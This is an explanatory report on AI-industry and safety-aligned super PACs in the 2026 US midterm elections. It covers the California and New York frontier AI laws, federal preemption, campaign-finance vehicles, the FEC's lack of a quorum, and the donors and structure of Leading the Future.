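# AI Super PACs in the 2026 US Midterm Elections

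## How AI regulation became an election spending fight

In the 2026 US midterm elections, companies, investors and executives in artificial intelligence (AI) spent heavily to influence who writes the rules for their industry. Much of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate spending with them. The two largest AI groups said they had raised more than $200 million combined by the end of June, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026).

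The donors form two camps. Industry-backed groups, led by Leading the Future, favor light regulation and a single set of national rules. Meta, the owner of Facebook, funds committees with similar aims. Safety-aligned groups, led by Public First, favor binding safeguards on the most advanced AI, and their best-known funder is Anthropic, an AI company. The dispute grew out of laws that a few states wrote in 2025.

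### What the state laws require

A frontier AI law sets safety or transparency requirements for developers of the most capable AI models. California and New York passed the first two, and Illinois has since passed its own (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote California's law, SB 53, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). A California State Assembly analysis listed Anthropic among the bill's supporters. Two technology trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, and others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, said they would oppose it unless the legislature amended it. The industry was therefore already divided over state regulation before the election spending began.

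State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act (Palfreyman, 2026, *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies*). The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 after bargaining for a softer version. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. The original maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the final figures, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

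Much of the final text of New York's law (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) matches California's statute almost word for word (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Both define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law does not cover companies that only use other firms' models or build products on them.

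A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework has to describe how the company tests for catastrophic risk, what it does about the risks it finds, whether it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. An incident counts as catastrophic if a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

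The company must also publish a report summarizing its risk assessments with each new model. It must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Neither law sets a minimum level of safety for models or lets the state block a release because a model looks dangerous. The remaining differences between the laws are mostly in deadlines and enforcement.

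| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
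| Further provisions | Protection for employees who report dangers | Registration every two years; developers pay the costs of oversight |

Each state's attorney general sues for these penalties. Even the $3 million maximum is only about 0.6 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category, so cost alone does not explain why the industry fought these laws so hard.

### One rulebook or fifty

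The AI industry says it objects to having a different set of rules in each state. Its argument, as summarized by Stan (2026) in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, is that fifty different regimes would slow development and give China an advantage. President Donald Trump's executive order of December 2025 made a similar argument against "50 discordant" state standards, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The objection has a practical basis. A developer releases one model to the whole country, so it must either track every state's definitions and deadlines or follow the strictest set everywhere, in which case one large state ends up regulating for all the others.

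The objection is fairly weak when applied to the California and New York laws, though. They define the covered companies identically, and a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both deadlines. Both also allow state officials to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard. The objection has more force as a worry about future rules, since other states don't have to copy California. New York's office may also add reporting requirements by regulation, and the original RAISE Act used a different test for which companies it covered, based on spending on computing power.

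The industry wants federal preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can pass such a law because the US Constitution ranks valid federal law above state law. The law may set minimum requirements and let states add stricter ones, or it may prohibit stricter ones. It may also bar state rules while putting little in their place, which Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, described to CNBC as "preempting with nothing." An executive order cannot override a state statute, so Trump's order told federal agencies to challenge state laws instead. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

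The camps are closer on preemption than their advertising suggests. Brad Carson, who heads Public First's nonprofit, told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach. Leading the Future came to support the final RAISE Act, though it still opposed Bores, who had pushed for the tougher version. The camps dispute how much protection a federal law must contain before it displaces state laws. Congress has not yet passed such a law, and most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so a donor who wants a federal law needs allies in both parties.

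### Why a few million dollars can matter

Americans elect all 435 members of the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate every two years. For most seats, each party's voters choose a nominee in a primary, and the nominees then face each other in the November general election. Some states do this differently. California puts every candidate on one primary ballot and sends the top two to the general election regardless of party, and several southern states hold a runoff if nobody wins a majority.

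Most House districts are safe seats, where one party is almost certain to win in November, so that party's primary usually decides who holds the seat. New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, is one of them. When Bores ran there in 2026, WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report, noted that the Democratic primary would probably decide who replaced the retiring Representative Jerry Nadler.

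Outside money can also influence primaries more easily than general elections. Far fewer people vote, party labels don't help voters tell the candidates apart, and many of the candidates are unfamiliar. In a crowded field, a candidate may win with well under half the vote. To take a hypothetical but realistic example, if 80,000 people vote in a House primary, a super PAC with $2 million can spend $25 per voter. In a state legislative primary with 15,000 voters, $500,000 comes to about $33 per voter. Candidates' own fundraising, meanwhile, is subject to contribution limits in federal races and in many states.

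It is unclear whether the money reliably works. Katie Harbath, a consultant who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, described the AI groups' campaign to NPR as "a real experiment."

### The crypto model

AI donors copied the method of Fairshake, the super PAC that cryptocurrency companies used in the 2024 elections. Its main backers were the crypto firms Coinbase and Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

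Crypto-linked super PACs had raised more than $102 million by May 2024, the third-highest total among super PACs, according to figures Fortune (2024) reported from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. White (2024) cites a later Public Citizen count showing that crypto companies had supplied 48 percent of all corporate money in that year's federal elections by August. CNBC puts the eventual spending of Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, at $200 million. A fund of that size has some effect on Congress even before it is spent, because every member can imagine being its next target.

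Fairshake used part of the money to punish a few opponents. The most prominent was Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and distrusted the industry. He lost his seat, and Fairshake quickly claimed credit. It also spent smaller sums on candidates of both parties who were likely to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't* (White, 2026) calls this a "back the winners" strategy. The spending rewarded loyalty and inflated Fairshake's win rate, which the group claimed was 91 percent for 2024.

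Fairshake's ads rarely mentioned crypto. In California's 2024 Senate primary, it spent about $10 million against Representative Katie Porter on ads that attacked her honesty and her donors. Few voters choose a senator based on crypto policy, so the ads used whatever might sway them, but other politicians could see who had paid for them.

By 2025 the crypto industry's election spending seemed to have worked. Congress had passed a major law on stablecoins, which are digital currencies tied to the value of ordinary money, and a broader bill that the industry wanted was advancing. It is harder to say how much the spending contributed. Trump carried Ohio by about 11 points in 2024 and Brown lost by fewer than four, so Brown would have been at serious risk of losing even without Fairshake. In 2026 he won a Senate seat back, although the industry spent $64 million to stop him. But the spending can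 influence lawmakers without proof that it decides elections because, as White argues, much of the leverage comes from their fear.

Some of the same people applied the model to AI. Josh Vlasto, a leader of Fairshake, also co-leads Leading the Future, and Andreessen Horowitz has given the AI group $50 million, according to Public Citizen's *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (Claypool, 2026). Claypool uses "corporate supremacist" for super PACs that put one industry's interests ahead of any party or candidate and are ready to support or attack both Democrats and Republicans. He found three large ones in federal filings through the first quarter of 2026.

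| Industry | Corporate money to all super PACs | Industry's own super PAC | Corporate money to that super PAC | Share of that super PAC's funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | $189 million | Fairshake | $82 million | 60% |
| Big Tech and AI | $60 million | Leading the Future | $50 million | 67% |
| Online betting | $46 million | Win for America | $43 million | 100% |

Together these industries supplied $294 million of the $517 million that corporations had reported giving, already more than in all of the 2024 cycle. Another quarter's filings brought the corporate total to $646 million, according to Public Citizen's *New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026).

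Public Citizen campaigns to overturn the court ruling that allows this spending, and its label "corporate supremacist" reflects that aim. The figures come from public filings, but they cover only contributions by for-profit corporations to federal committees. They exclude the $25 million that OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave to Leading the Future as individuals, Meta's $65 million for state races, and Anthropic's $20 million pledge to Public First's nonprofit. The table therefore understates AI money on both sides and barely includes the safety-aligned side. The presence of that side is also the biggest difference from the crypto precedent, because Fairshake faced no comparably funded rival in 2024.

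### Timeline, August 2025 to November 2026

- August 2025: Leading the Future launches. It is the main industry-backed group, for light rules and a single national standard.
- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- October 2025: Bores enters the primary in New York's 12th District.
- Late 2025: Public First launches to counter Leading the Future, as Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, recounts. It is the main safety-aligned group, for stronger safeguards and for the lawmakers who write them.
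- December 11, 2025: Trump signs the executive order against state AI laws, on the date given by Mondaq.
- December 19, 2025: Hochul signs the RAISE Act.
- February 2026: Anthropic announces its $20 million gift to Public First's nonprofit. News breaks of Meta's $65 million for state races, where it backs candidates friendly to the industry.
- March 2026: AI and crypto groups spend nearly $20 million on Illinois's Democratic primaries and mostly lose, in the words of an Associated Press headline in Fortune.
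- March 27, 2026: Hochul signs the final, softened RAISE Act, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.
- June 23, 2026: Bores finishes second to Micah Lasher, a fellow assemblymember who had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act.
- November 3, 2026: In the general election, the AI super PACs lose their largest bet of the autumn, in South Carolina, as Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports.
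- November 17, 2026: New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announces a unit to enforce the RAISE Act. A week earlier the state had opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

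## The legal vehicles that carry the money

In the 2026 elections, an individual could give a federal candidate at most $3,500 per election, and corporations could not give to candidates at all. Greg Brockman gave Leading the Future $12.5 million, more than 3,500 times the individual limit. He could give that much because Leading the Future was a super PAC, a kind of committee made possible by two court rulings in 2010.

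### The two rulings behind the super PAC

Both rulings build on Buckley v. Valeo (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress could limit contributions to a candidate because of the risk of quid pro quo corruption, where a donor gives in exchange for an official favor. The Court also held that Congress could not limit independent expenditures, meaning money spent to urge a vote for or against a named candidate without coordinating with any campaign.

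Citizens United v. FEC extended that freedom to corporations and unions. (The Federal Election Commission, or FEC, collects spending reports and enforces federal campaign finance law.) Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit, wanted to distribute and advertise a film attacking Hillary Clinton, but federal law barred corporations from paying for such material close to an election. In January 2010, five of the nine justices held that the ban violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. They reasoned that independent spending cannot corrupt a candidate because the candidate has no part in it. Eight justices upheld the disclosure rules.

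That ruling covered corporate spending but left in place a $5,000 annual cap on what one person could give to a political committee. SpeechNow.org, a group that planned to make only independent expenditures, challenged the cap, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. struck it down for such groups in March 2010. Campaign Legal Center's *Dinner Table Action et al. v. Schneider et al*, a case summary by an advocacy group that wants limits restored, explains that the judges relied on the Supreme Court's premise that independent spending cannot corrupt, and concluded that contributions funding it cannot either. The court kept the requirements to register and name donors. A few months later the FEC confirmed that these committees could also take corporate and union money.

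Citizens United let companies spend on elections, and SpeechNow let any number of donors pool unlimited sums in one committee. The Supreme Court has never reviewed SpeechNow (Bangor Daily News, 2025), and opponents of super PACs now challenge it in their lawsuits.

### What each vehicle may do

AI donors use other vehicles besides super PACs, and each has its own limits and its own degree of secrecy.

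| Vehicle | May raise | May spend on | Coordination with candidates | Donors' names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super PAC | Unlimited sums from people, companies and unions | Unlimited independent expenditures, but no gifts to federal candidates | Not allowed on ads | Public above $200 a year, through the FEC |
| 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Unlimited sums | Lobbying, issue ads and gifts to super PACs; election work may not be its main activity | Not allowed on election ads | Usually secret |
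| Corporate PAC funded by employees | $5,000 a year per person, mostly from managers and shareholders | Gifts of up to $5,000 per candidate per election | Allowed within that limit | Public above $200 a year, through the FEC |
| Political organization that reports to the IRS, the federal tax agency | Unlimited sums under federal law | Mainly state and local elections and issue ads | Depends on state law | Public from $200 a year, through the IRS |
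| State independent expenditure committee | Unlimited sums in most states | Independent expenditures in state and local races | Not allowed | Public, on each state's own terms |

The corporate PAC is the oldest legal vehicle and the least useful for a campaign of this size. A company may pay the PAC's running costs, but the money the PAC gives to candidates has to come from individuals. State races have different rules, and the big donors have set up separate committees for them. Meta files with the IRS for part of its state work, and Leading the Future sent $3 million to a Florida committee in early 2026.

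A company that holds a federal contract, as AI companies that sell to the Pentagon do, may not give to a super PAC. Its executives may still give their own money, and the company may still support a 501(c)(4) nonprofit's general work.

### Following one gift

Brockman's gift went to the lead committee of a network. A network consists of a lead committee, its party arms (super PACs that spend only on Democrats or only on Republicans) and an affiliated nonprofit. Money from the lead committee reaches a voter's screen like this:

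1. Brockman gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future on September 12, 2025, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a profile in an online database of political spending. The committee had to report his name, employer, amount and date. Its filing for the second half of 2025 came out at the end of January, more than four months after the gift.
2. In the second quarter of 2026 Leading the Future transferred $10 million to Think Big, its Democratic arm, as Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* found in the filings. Think Big's own report names Leading the Future as the source of that money. Brockman's name does not appear beside it.
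3. Think Big bought ads against Alex Bores and spent $8.2 million opposing him in all. A federal ad must name the committee that paid for it and state that no candidate authorized it. It does not have to name the committee's donors.
4. Once an ad runs, a fast reporting deadline applies. Up to the 20th day before an election, a committee must report within 48 hours when its independent spending on a race reaches $10,000. After that it has 24 hours, and the threshold falls to $1,000. For New York's June 23 primary the shorter deadline applied from June 4. These reports give the amount, the vendor and the candidate, but again no donors.

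A viewer could therefore trace the ad to Brockman through two sets of public filings. Nobody can say how much of his money went into the ads against Bores, because the gifts are pooled in one account. The Brockmans' $25 million is a third of the lead committee's $75.1 million, so a proportional split would assign them about $2.7 million of the $8.2 million.

Donors are harder to trace when the money passes through a nonprofit. In the same quarter, Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Democratic arm of the Public First network, received nearly $10 million from the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. The super PAC has to name Public First Action as the source, but Public First Action does not have to name its own donors. Anthropic's $20 million is publicly known because Anthropic announced it, and since Anthropic restricted how the nonprofit may use its gifts, we can't assume that its money paid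 for any particular ad. Brad Carson told Axios for *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* that Public First Action had more than $50 million on hand by April. Anthropic was still its only disclosed donor, so at least $30 million came from undisclosed sources.

Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, has the same privilege. Such groups can also skip the super PAC and advertise directly. According to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, an ad that avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat" can praise or attack a candidate by name and still count as an issue ad, and the group generally has to make public only an annual tax return showing its total income. However, a group that spends more than $10,000 on television or radio ads naming a federal candidate in the last 30 days before a primary, or the last 60 before a general election, must report the spending within 24 hours.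 The rule doesn't cover online ads, and even when it applies, the group can usually leave out donors who gave for its general purposes and not for the ads.

### Why published totals disagree

These gaps explain much of the confusion over how much AI money there was. All the figures below are for Leading the Future or its network.

| Published figure | Where it comes from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
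| $125 million raised in the second half of 2025 | The group's own statement | Super PACs and nonprofits |
| $50.3 million raised in the same months | FEC filing | Lead committee only |
| More than $140 million raised by April 2026 | The group's own statement | Super PACs and affiliated groups |
| $75.1 million raised | Citation Needed | Lead committee only |
| $80.8 million raised | Citation Needed | Lead committee and both party arms |
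| $37.3 million spent | Citation Needed | Independent expenditures in federal races |

Pledges and nonprofit money probably account for the largest gap. The three super PACs' filings for 2025 show about $51 million from outside donors, $74 million less than the network said it had raised. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave another $25 million on February 11, 2026, which the network may have already counted as a pledge. The network also said it began 2026 with $70 million in cash, but the super PACs reported a total of about $50 million, so the other $20 million was presumably in nonprofits. The filings don't show whether the rest of the $74 million was pledged, already spent or something else.

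Double counting also inflates totals. By the end of June, Leading the Future had sent $20 million to each of its two party arms. Adding up the receipts of all three committees therefore gives about $116 million, although donors had put in only about $76 million. Citation Needed mostly avoids this, but its $80.8 million total seems to count one $5 million transfer twice. It credits Think Big with raising $5.5 million, but NOTUS found that $5 million of that came from Leading the Future.

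Researchers also classify the same gifts differently. Public Citizen counts $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz as corporate money, but NOTUS describes the first $25 million as personal gifts from the firm's two founders.

The $37.3 million spending total is a minimum for what the Leading the Future network spent on politics, because it leaves out nonprofit issue ads, state races, staff and polling. The last regular report before the general election covered money received up to October 14, and the next was not due until December 3, so a donor who gave to a super PAC in late October could stay unnamed until a month after the vote. Building the Future, a committee that is part of the network and supports candidates friendly to data centers, only began running ads in mid-October.

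### Coordination and its gaps

The courts let super PACs spend unlimited money on the assumption that they act separately from candidates. If a super PAC and a candidate work together on an ad, the law treats the ad as a contribution to the candidate, which a super PAC may not make.

The FEC counts an ad as coordinated only if it meets all three parts of a test. First, someone other than the campaign must pay for it. Second, its content must be electoral, for instance by urging a vote or by naming a House or Senate candidate in the candidate's own district or state within 90 days of the election. Third, there must be conduct that links the campaign and the group behind the ad. This part is met if the campaign asked for the ad, helped shape it or discussed its plans in substance with the group. It can also be met if a shared consultant, or someone who left the campaign within the past 120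 days, passed on inside information.

The simplest way around the coordination rules is to communicate in public. Campaigns post unedited video and suggested messages on their websites, often inside a red box, and super PACs use them. The FEC generally does not treat the use of public information as coordination. A consultant can work for both a campaign and a super PAC behind an internal firewall. Candidates may appear at a super PAC's fundraisers, as long as they don't ask for more than $5,000 themselves. In 2024 the FEC also advised that a campaign and an outside group may plan paid door-to-door canvassing together, because canvassing is not the kind of public advertising the coordination test covers.

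Outside groups can legally work with each other. Leading the Future and its partisan affiliates can share donors, staff and a plan, as can the committees linked to Public First.

These gaps probably matter less to AI donors than to a super PAC devoted to one candidate. A group that wants many lawmakers to fear or welcome its money can announce its targets in a press release. Leading the Future's position on the RAISE Act, for example, is public, so candidates don't need a private conversation to learn it.

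### An election without a working regulator

The FEC had no quorum at any point in the campaign. It has six seats, and most of its important decisions need four votes. Early in 2025, Trump removed Ellen Weintraub, a Democratic commissioner. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, no president had previously removed a commissioner from the opposing party without naming a replacement. A Republican's resignation then left the agency with fewer than four members on May 1, 2025, three months before Leading the Future launched.

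Trump nominated two Republicans to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in February 2026. Democratic senators objected that he had named no Democrats (Office of Senator Padilla, *Padilla, Schumer, Colleagues Blast Trump for Nominating Only Republican Commissioners*). But Republicans controlled the Senate, which failed to act on the nominations. Greenwood (2026) reported in *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees* that the FEC still had only two commissioners, both Democrats, three days after the November election.

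FEC staff still published filings, reviewed them for errors and accepted complaints, according to *Statement of Chair Shana M. Broussard on the One-Year Anniversary* (Broussard, 2026). But the agency could not close enforcement cases, write rules or issue the advisory opinions that committees rely on when the law is unclear. NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* reported that the agency had imposed no fines so far in fiscal year 2026, compared with about $3.6 million in fiscal year 2022.

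The size of the FEC's enforcement backlog is uncertain. NOTUS's *The FEC's Investigation Backlog is Growing* quotes Broussard's count of 195 pending enforcement matters. Public Citizen also attributes to her a count of stalled matters that rose from 154 to 307 in a year. The two counts may cover different stages of a case.

Campaign finance law stayed in force, and some enforcement was still possible. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Justice Department can prosecute knowing and willful violations without the FEC. The law firm Perkins Coie reminded clients that the government has five years to bring a case, and that the FEC cleared its backlog quickly the last time it regained a quorum. The risk of later enforcement gives a careful committee a reason to comply, but a fine in 2029 would do little to deter a group that exists to win one election.

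Private parties can seek enforcement in court, but the process is slower. If the FEC has not acted on a complaint after 120 days, the person who filed it can sue the agency. If a judge finds the delay unlawful and the FEC still does not act within 30 days, that person can sue the alleged violator. In April 2026 the FEC told a federal court that it could not authorize its own defense in one lawsuit because it lacked a quorum (FEC, 2026).

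Disclosure was therefore the part of the system that still worked, but it was not entirely secure. The FEC's electronic filing system had outages days before the November election, after what former commissioners described as a suspected hack.

### Attempts to change the rules

In the cycle's one major ruling, NRSC v. FEC, the Supreme Court on June 30, 2026, struck down limits on how much a political party may spend in coordination with its own candidates. The ruling didn't change the rules for super PACs. The law firm Covington (2026) noted that it also left in place the limits on corporate PACs and on individual contributions to candidates and parties, as well as companies' freedom to fund outside groups. A party can now do more with a large donor's money, but it still can't accept $12.5 million from one person for a candidate's campaign.

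The Court's reasoning may matter more to AI money than the ruling itself. The FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the government may now restrict campaign money only to prevent quid pro quo corruption or its appearance. The Court expressly rejected undue influence as a reason for limits, although the usual complaint about AI super PACs is that they give a few companies too much sway over lawmakers. It also relied on disclosure to stop donors from evading the remaining limits, but disclosure is weakest when a nonprofit passes the money on.

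Maine's voters have made the most direct challenge to SpeechNow. In November 2024, nearly 75 percent approved a $5,000 annual cap on gifts to committees for independent spending in state and local races. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maine blocked the law in July 2025, and a federal appeals court in Boston heard the case a year later. In *Federal appeals court hears Maine test case on regulating super PACs*, Davis (2026) reported that one judge asked whether a million-dollar gift to a super PAC set up for one candidate would at least look corrupt. The challengers' lawyer replied that donors have a settled right to fund such groups. A second judge wondered whether that right lets a group raise its money from "one guy" or whether the group must go to a thousand people.

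The law's defenders say that experience has disproved SpeechNow's premise. Equal Citizens (2025), the nonprofit behind the referendum, cites the 2015 indictment of Senator Robert Menendez, in which prosecutors alleged that he promised favors in return for super PAC money. The case ended without a conviction, but the alleged bargain is the kind that the SpeechNow judges thought impossible. The argument fits a super PAC built around one politician better than the AI networks, which spread their money over dozens of races. If Maine wins, the conflict with SpeechNow would probably take the question to the Supreme Court.

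Hawaii and Montana have tried to get around Citizens United instead. Corporations get their legal powers from the states, so these measures leave election spending out of the powers the state grants. Hawaii's governor signed such a law in May 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027 (Kelleher, *New Hawaii law targets corporate influence in politics after Citizens United ruling*, 2026). A local think tank sued within weeks (Bloomberg Government, *Hawaii Corporate Political Donation Ban Draws Challenge*, 2026). Both measures cover nonprofits as well as companies, so they would stop donors from using nonprofits to hide their names, but people like the Brockmans could still spend their own money.

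Montana voters approved Initiative 194 with 65 percent of the vote on November 3, and opponents filed a federal lawsuit to overturn it the same day (Winger 2026, *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative*). Two weeks later, the state's attorney general announced that his office would not defend the measure in federal court (Ambarian 2026, *AG Knudsen won't defend Montana political spending in federal court*).

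## Leading the Future: donors, structure and aims

Leading the Future is the largest of the AI networks. It combines most of the vehicles the law allows: a lead super PAC, party arms, a state committee and a 501(c)(4) nonprofit. It registered with the FEC on August 15, 2025, and ten days later announced that donors had committed more than $100 million.

### Leaders and aims

Two political consultants run the network, one from each party. Zac Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a digital strategy firm that has worked for more than half of the Republican leadership in Congress. Josh Vlasto, who also helped lead Fairshake, was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to New York Governor Andrew Cuomo, both Democrats. Their biographies appear in the launch announcement, which the business news site Georgia CEO reprinted as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S.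 AI Leadership* (2025).

In the announcement, the network promised to support candidates who shared its "pro-AI agenda" and oppose those who did not, in both primaries and general elections. It described the agenda largely as opposition to policies that hold back innovation, help China overtake the United States in AI or delay the technology's benefits. It planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio and expand across the country in 2026. Pending legislation probably explains much of that list, since New York, California and Illinois all later enacted frontier AI laws.

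Candidates can support AI regulation and still get the network's money, as long as they want Congress to do the regulating. In April 2026 Moffatt and Vlasto told Axios that they judge candidates by their commitment to a "national regulatory framework" that creates jobs and protects users, families and communities. The three Democrats the network endorsed in May had all said that AI needs regulation, for reasons that included privacy, security, jobs and the environment, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

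The statements don't specify what the framework must require of AI developers, so a candidate can pass the test by endorsing a national framework without committing to any particular safeguard. This also gives Moffatt and Vlasto a lot of discretion over who counts as an ally.

### The donors

Almost all the money in the network's federal super PACs came from four people. The table combines Citation Needed's list of gifts with reporting by NOTUS and a complaint that Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed with the FEC.

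| Donor | Amount | Date | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz | $25 million | Half on August 22, 2025, half on February 11, 2026 | Leading the Future |
| Ben Horowitz, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz | $25 million | Half on August 22, 2025, half on February 11, 2026 | Leading the Future |
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | $12.5 million | September 12, 2025 | Leading the Future |
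| Anna Brockman | $12.5 million | September 12, 2025 | Leading the Future |
| Ron Conway, founder of the investment firm SV Angel | $500,000 | October 21, 2025 | Think Big |
| Joe Lonsdale, co-founder of the data company Palantir, through Lonsdale Enterprises | $250,000 | 2025 | American Mission |
| Perplexity, an AI search company | $100,000 | 2025 | Leading the Future |

Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave $75 million of the roughly $76 million total. All seven donors were involved in the launch. The network said then that it expected other prominent firms and individuals to join within weeks, but no other large donor had appeared in the super PACs' filings by the election. Others may have given to the nonprofit, which doesn't have to name its donors.

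The complaint lists $25 million from each Andreessen Horowitz founder and $50 million from the firm. These entries must describe the same $50 million, not a combined $100 million, because the lead committee had raised only about $75 million from all donors.

### Who does what inside the network

The lead committee raises the money and passes most of it on. As of late April 2026, it had reported no independent expenditures of its own, according to Campaign Legal Center. The ads came from its party arms, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Their mission statements are nearly identical. Each group promises to back its own party's candidates who hold a "pro-innovation, pro-AI vision" and to oppose those who don't.

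Dividing the network by party helps in primaries because Democratic voters see ads from Think Big, which supports only Democrats, even though the same donors pay for Republican ads elsewhere. Overall, the network leaned Republican. By Citation Needed's count, half of its spending on federal races supported Republicans, 28 percent supported Democrats, and the remaining 22 percent opposed one Democrat, Alex Bores.

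Building the Future joined late in the cycle to help candidates who favor data centers, the large computing sites that run AI models. It spent $2.5 million. Citation Needed lists no donors to the group, so the money presumably came from elsewhere in the network. A state committee, American Mission Florida, supported Republican Byron Donalds for governor. Florida was a center of the debate over state AI laws (WYSU, 2026).

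The nonprofit, Build American AI, works on policy and public opinion and is led by executive director Nathan Leamer. Under the launch plan, the network's nonprofits would develop policy, score legislators' records, organize supporters and answer critics quickly. Build American AI's first big project, in November 2025, was a $10 million campaign to persuade Congress to override state AI laws (Newsio, *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing 'uniform' national policy*, 2025).

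It is unclear who paid for this work. NOTUS reported that the lead committee gave $5 million each to Think Big, American Mission and Build American AI in 2025. But the committee raised $50.3 million that year and ended it with $39.3 million, so it can have spent only about $11 million. Think Big and American Mission received $10 million of that, leaving at most about $1 million for Build American AI. The nonprofit's money probably came mostly from donors who gave to it directly.

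### Two companies in Delaware

The party arms' spending is also hard to trace. By late April 2026, about 97 percent of Think Big's spending had gone to a company called Lantern Production Consultants, and about 94 percent of American Mission's had gone to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, and both use mail centers in Nevada as their addresses.

Campaign Legal Center argues that this arrangement breaks the law. A super PAC must report whom it pays. Naming a genuine vendor is normally enough, even if the vendor hires others for part of the work. But if the company is only an extension of the super PAC, the committee must name the firms the company hires. The center notes in its complaint that neither company has a website and that no other federal committee reports paying Summit Ridge. American Mission alone reported paying Summit Ridge for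 television and digital advertising, text messages, consulting, website services and banking fees, an odd range for a new firm with one known group of clients.

This is good circumstantial evidence, but it doesn't prove that the companies are shells. Leading the Future told Wired that its methods are legal, and the FEC lacked the quorum it needed to rule on the complaint. The sums kept growing, and by late October Lantern had received $21.3 million and Summit Ridge $17.4 million, according to The Intercept's analysis, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

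Shanna Ports, a lawyer at Campaign Legal Center, suggested to The Intercept that the real vendors may not want to be identified. That's plausible, since a consultant could lose other clients over work for an unpopular industry. The secrecy also makes the coordination rules harder to enforce, because outsiders who don't know a super PAC's consultants can't check whether it shares any with a campaign.

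### What came in and what was left

The table shows the network's public statements alongside its federal filings. The amounts raised and transferred are running totals, and the amount raised includes only gifts from outside the network.

| Date | Network's own statement | Raised by its federal super PACs | Transferred by the lead committee | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 25, 2025 | More than $100 million committed | $25 million | None reported | Not reported |
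| December 31, 2025 | $125 million raised, $70 million in cash | About $51 million | $10 million to party arms | $49.6 million in all super PACs |
| March 31, 2026 | More than $140 million raised | About $76 million | $23 million, including $3 million to Florida | About $51 million in the lead committee |
| June 30, 2026 | No separate figure | About $76 million | $43 million | $31.5 million in the lead committee |
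| October 2026, last report before the election | No separate figure | About $76 million | No total available | $34 million across the network |
| After November 3, 2026 | No separate figure | About $76 million | No total available | Just over $20 million |

Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reports the cash total for the end of 2025, and Axios reports the figures for March and June. The network announced its $140 million total in April, a couple of weeks after the quarter ended.

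The $125 million announced for 2025 must have included at least part of the $25 million that Andreessen and Horowitz gave in February, because the announced total rose by only about $15 million between January and April.

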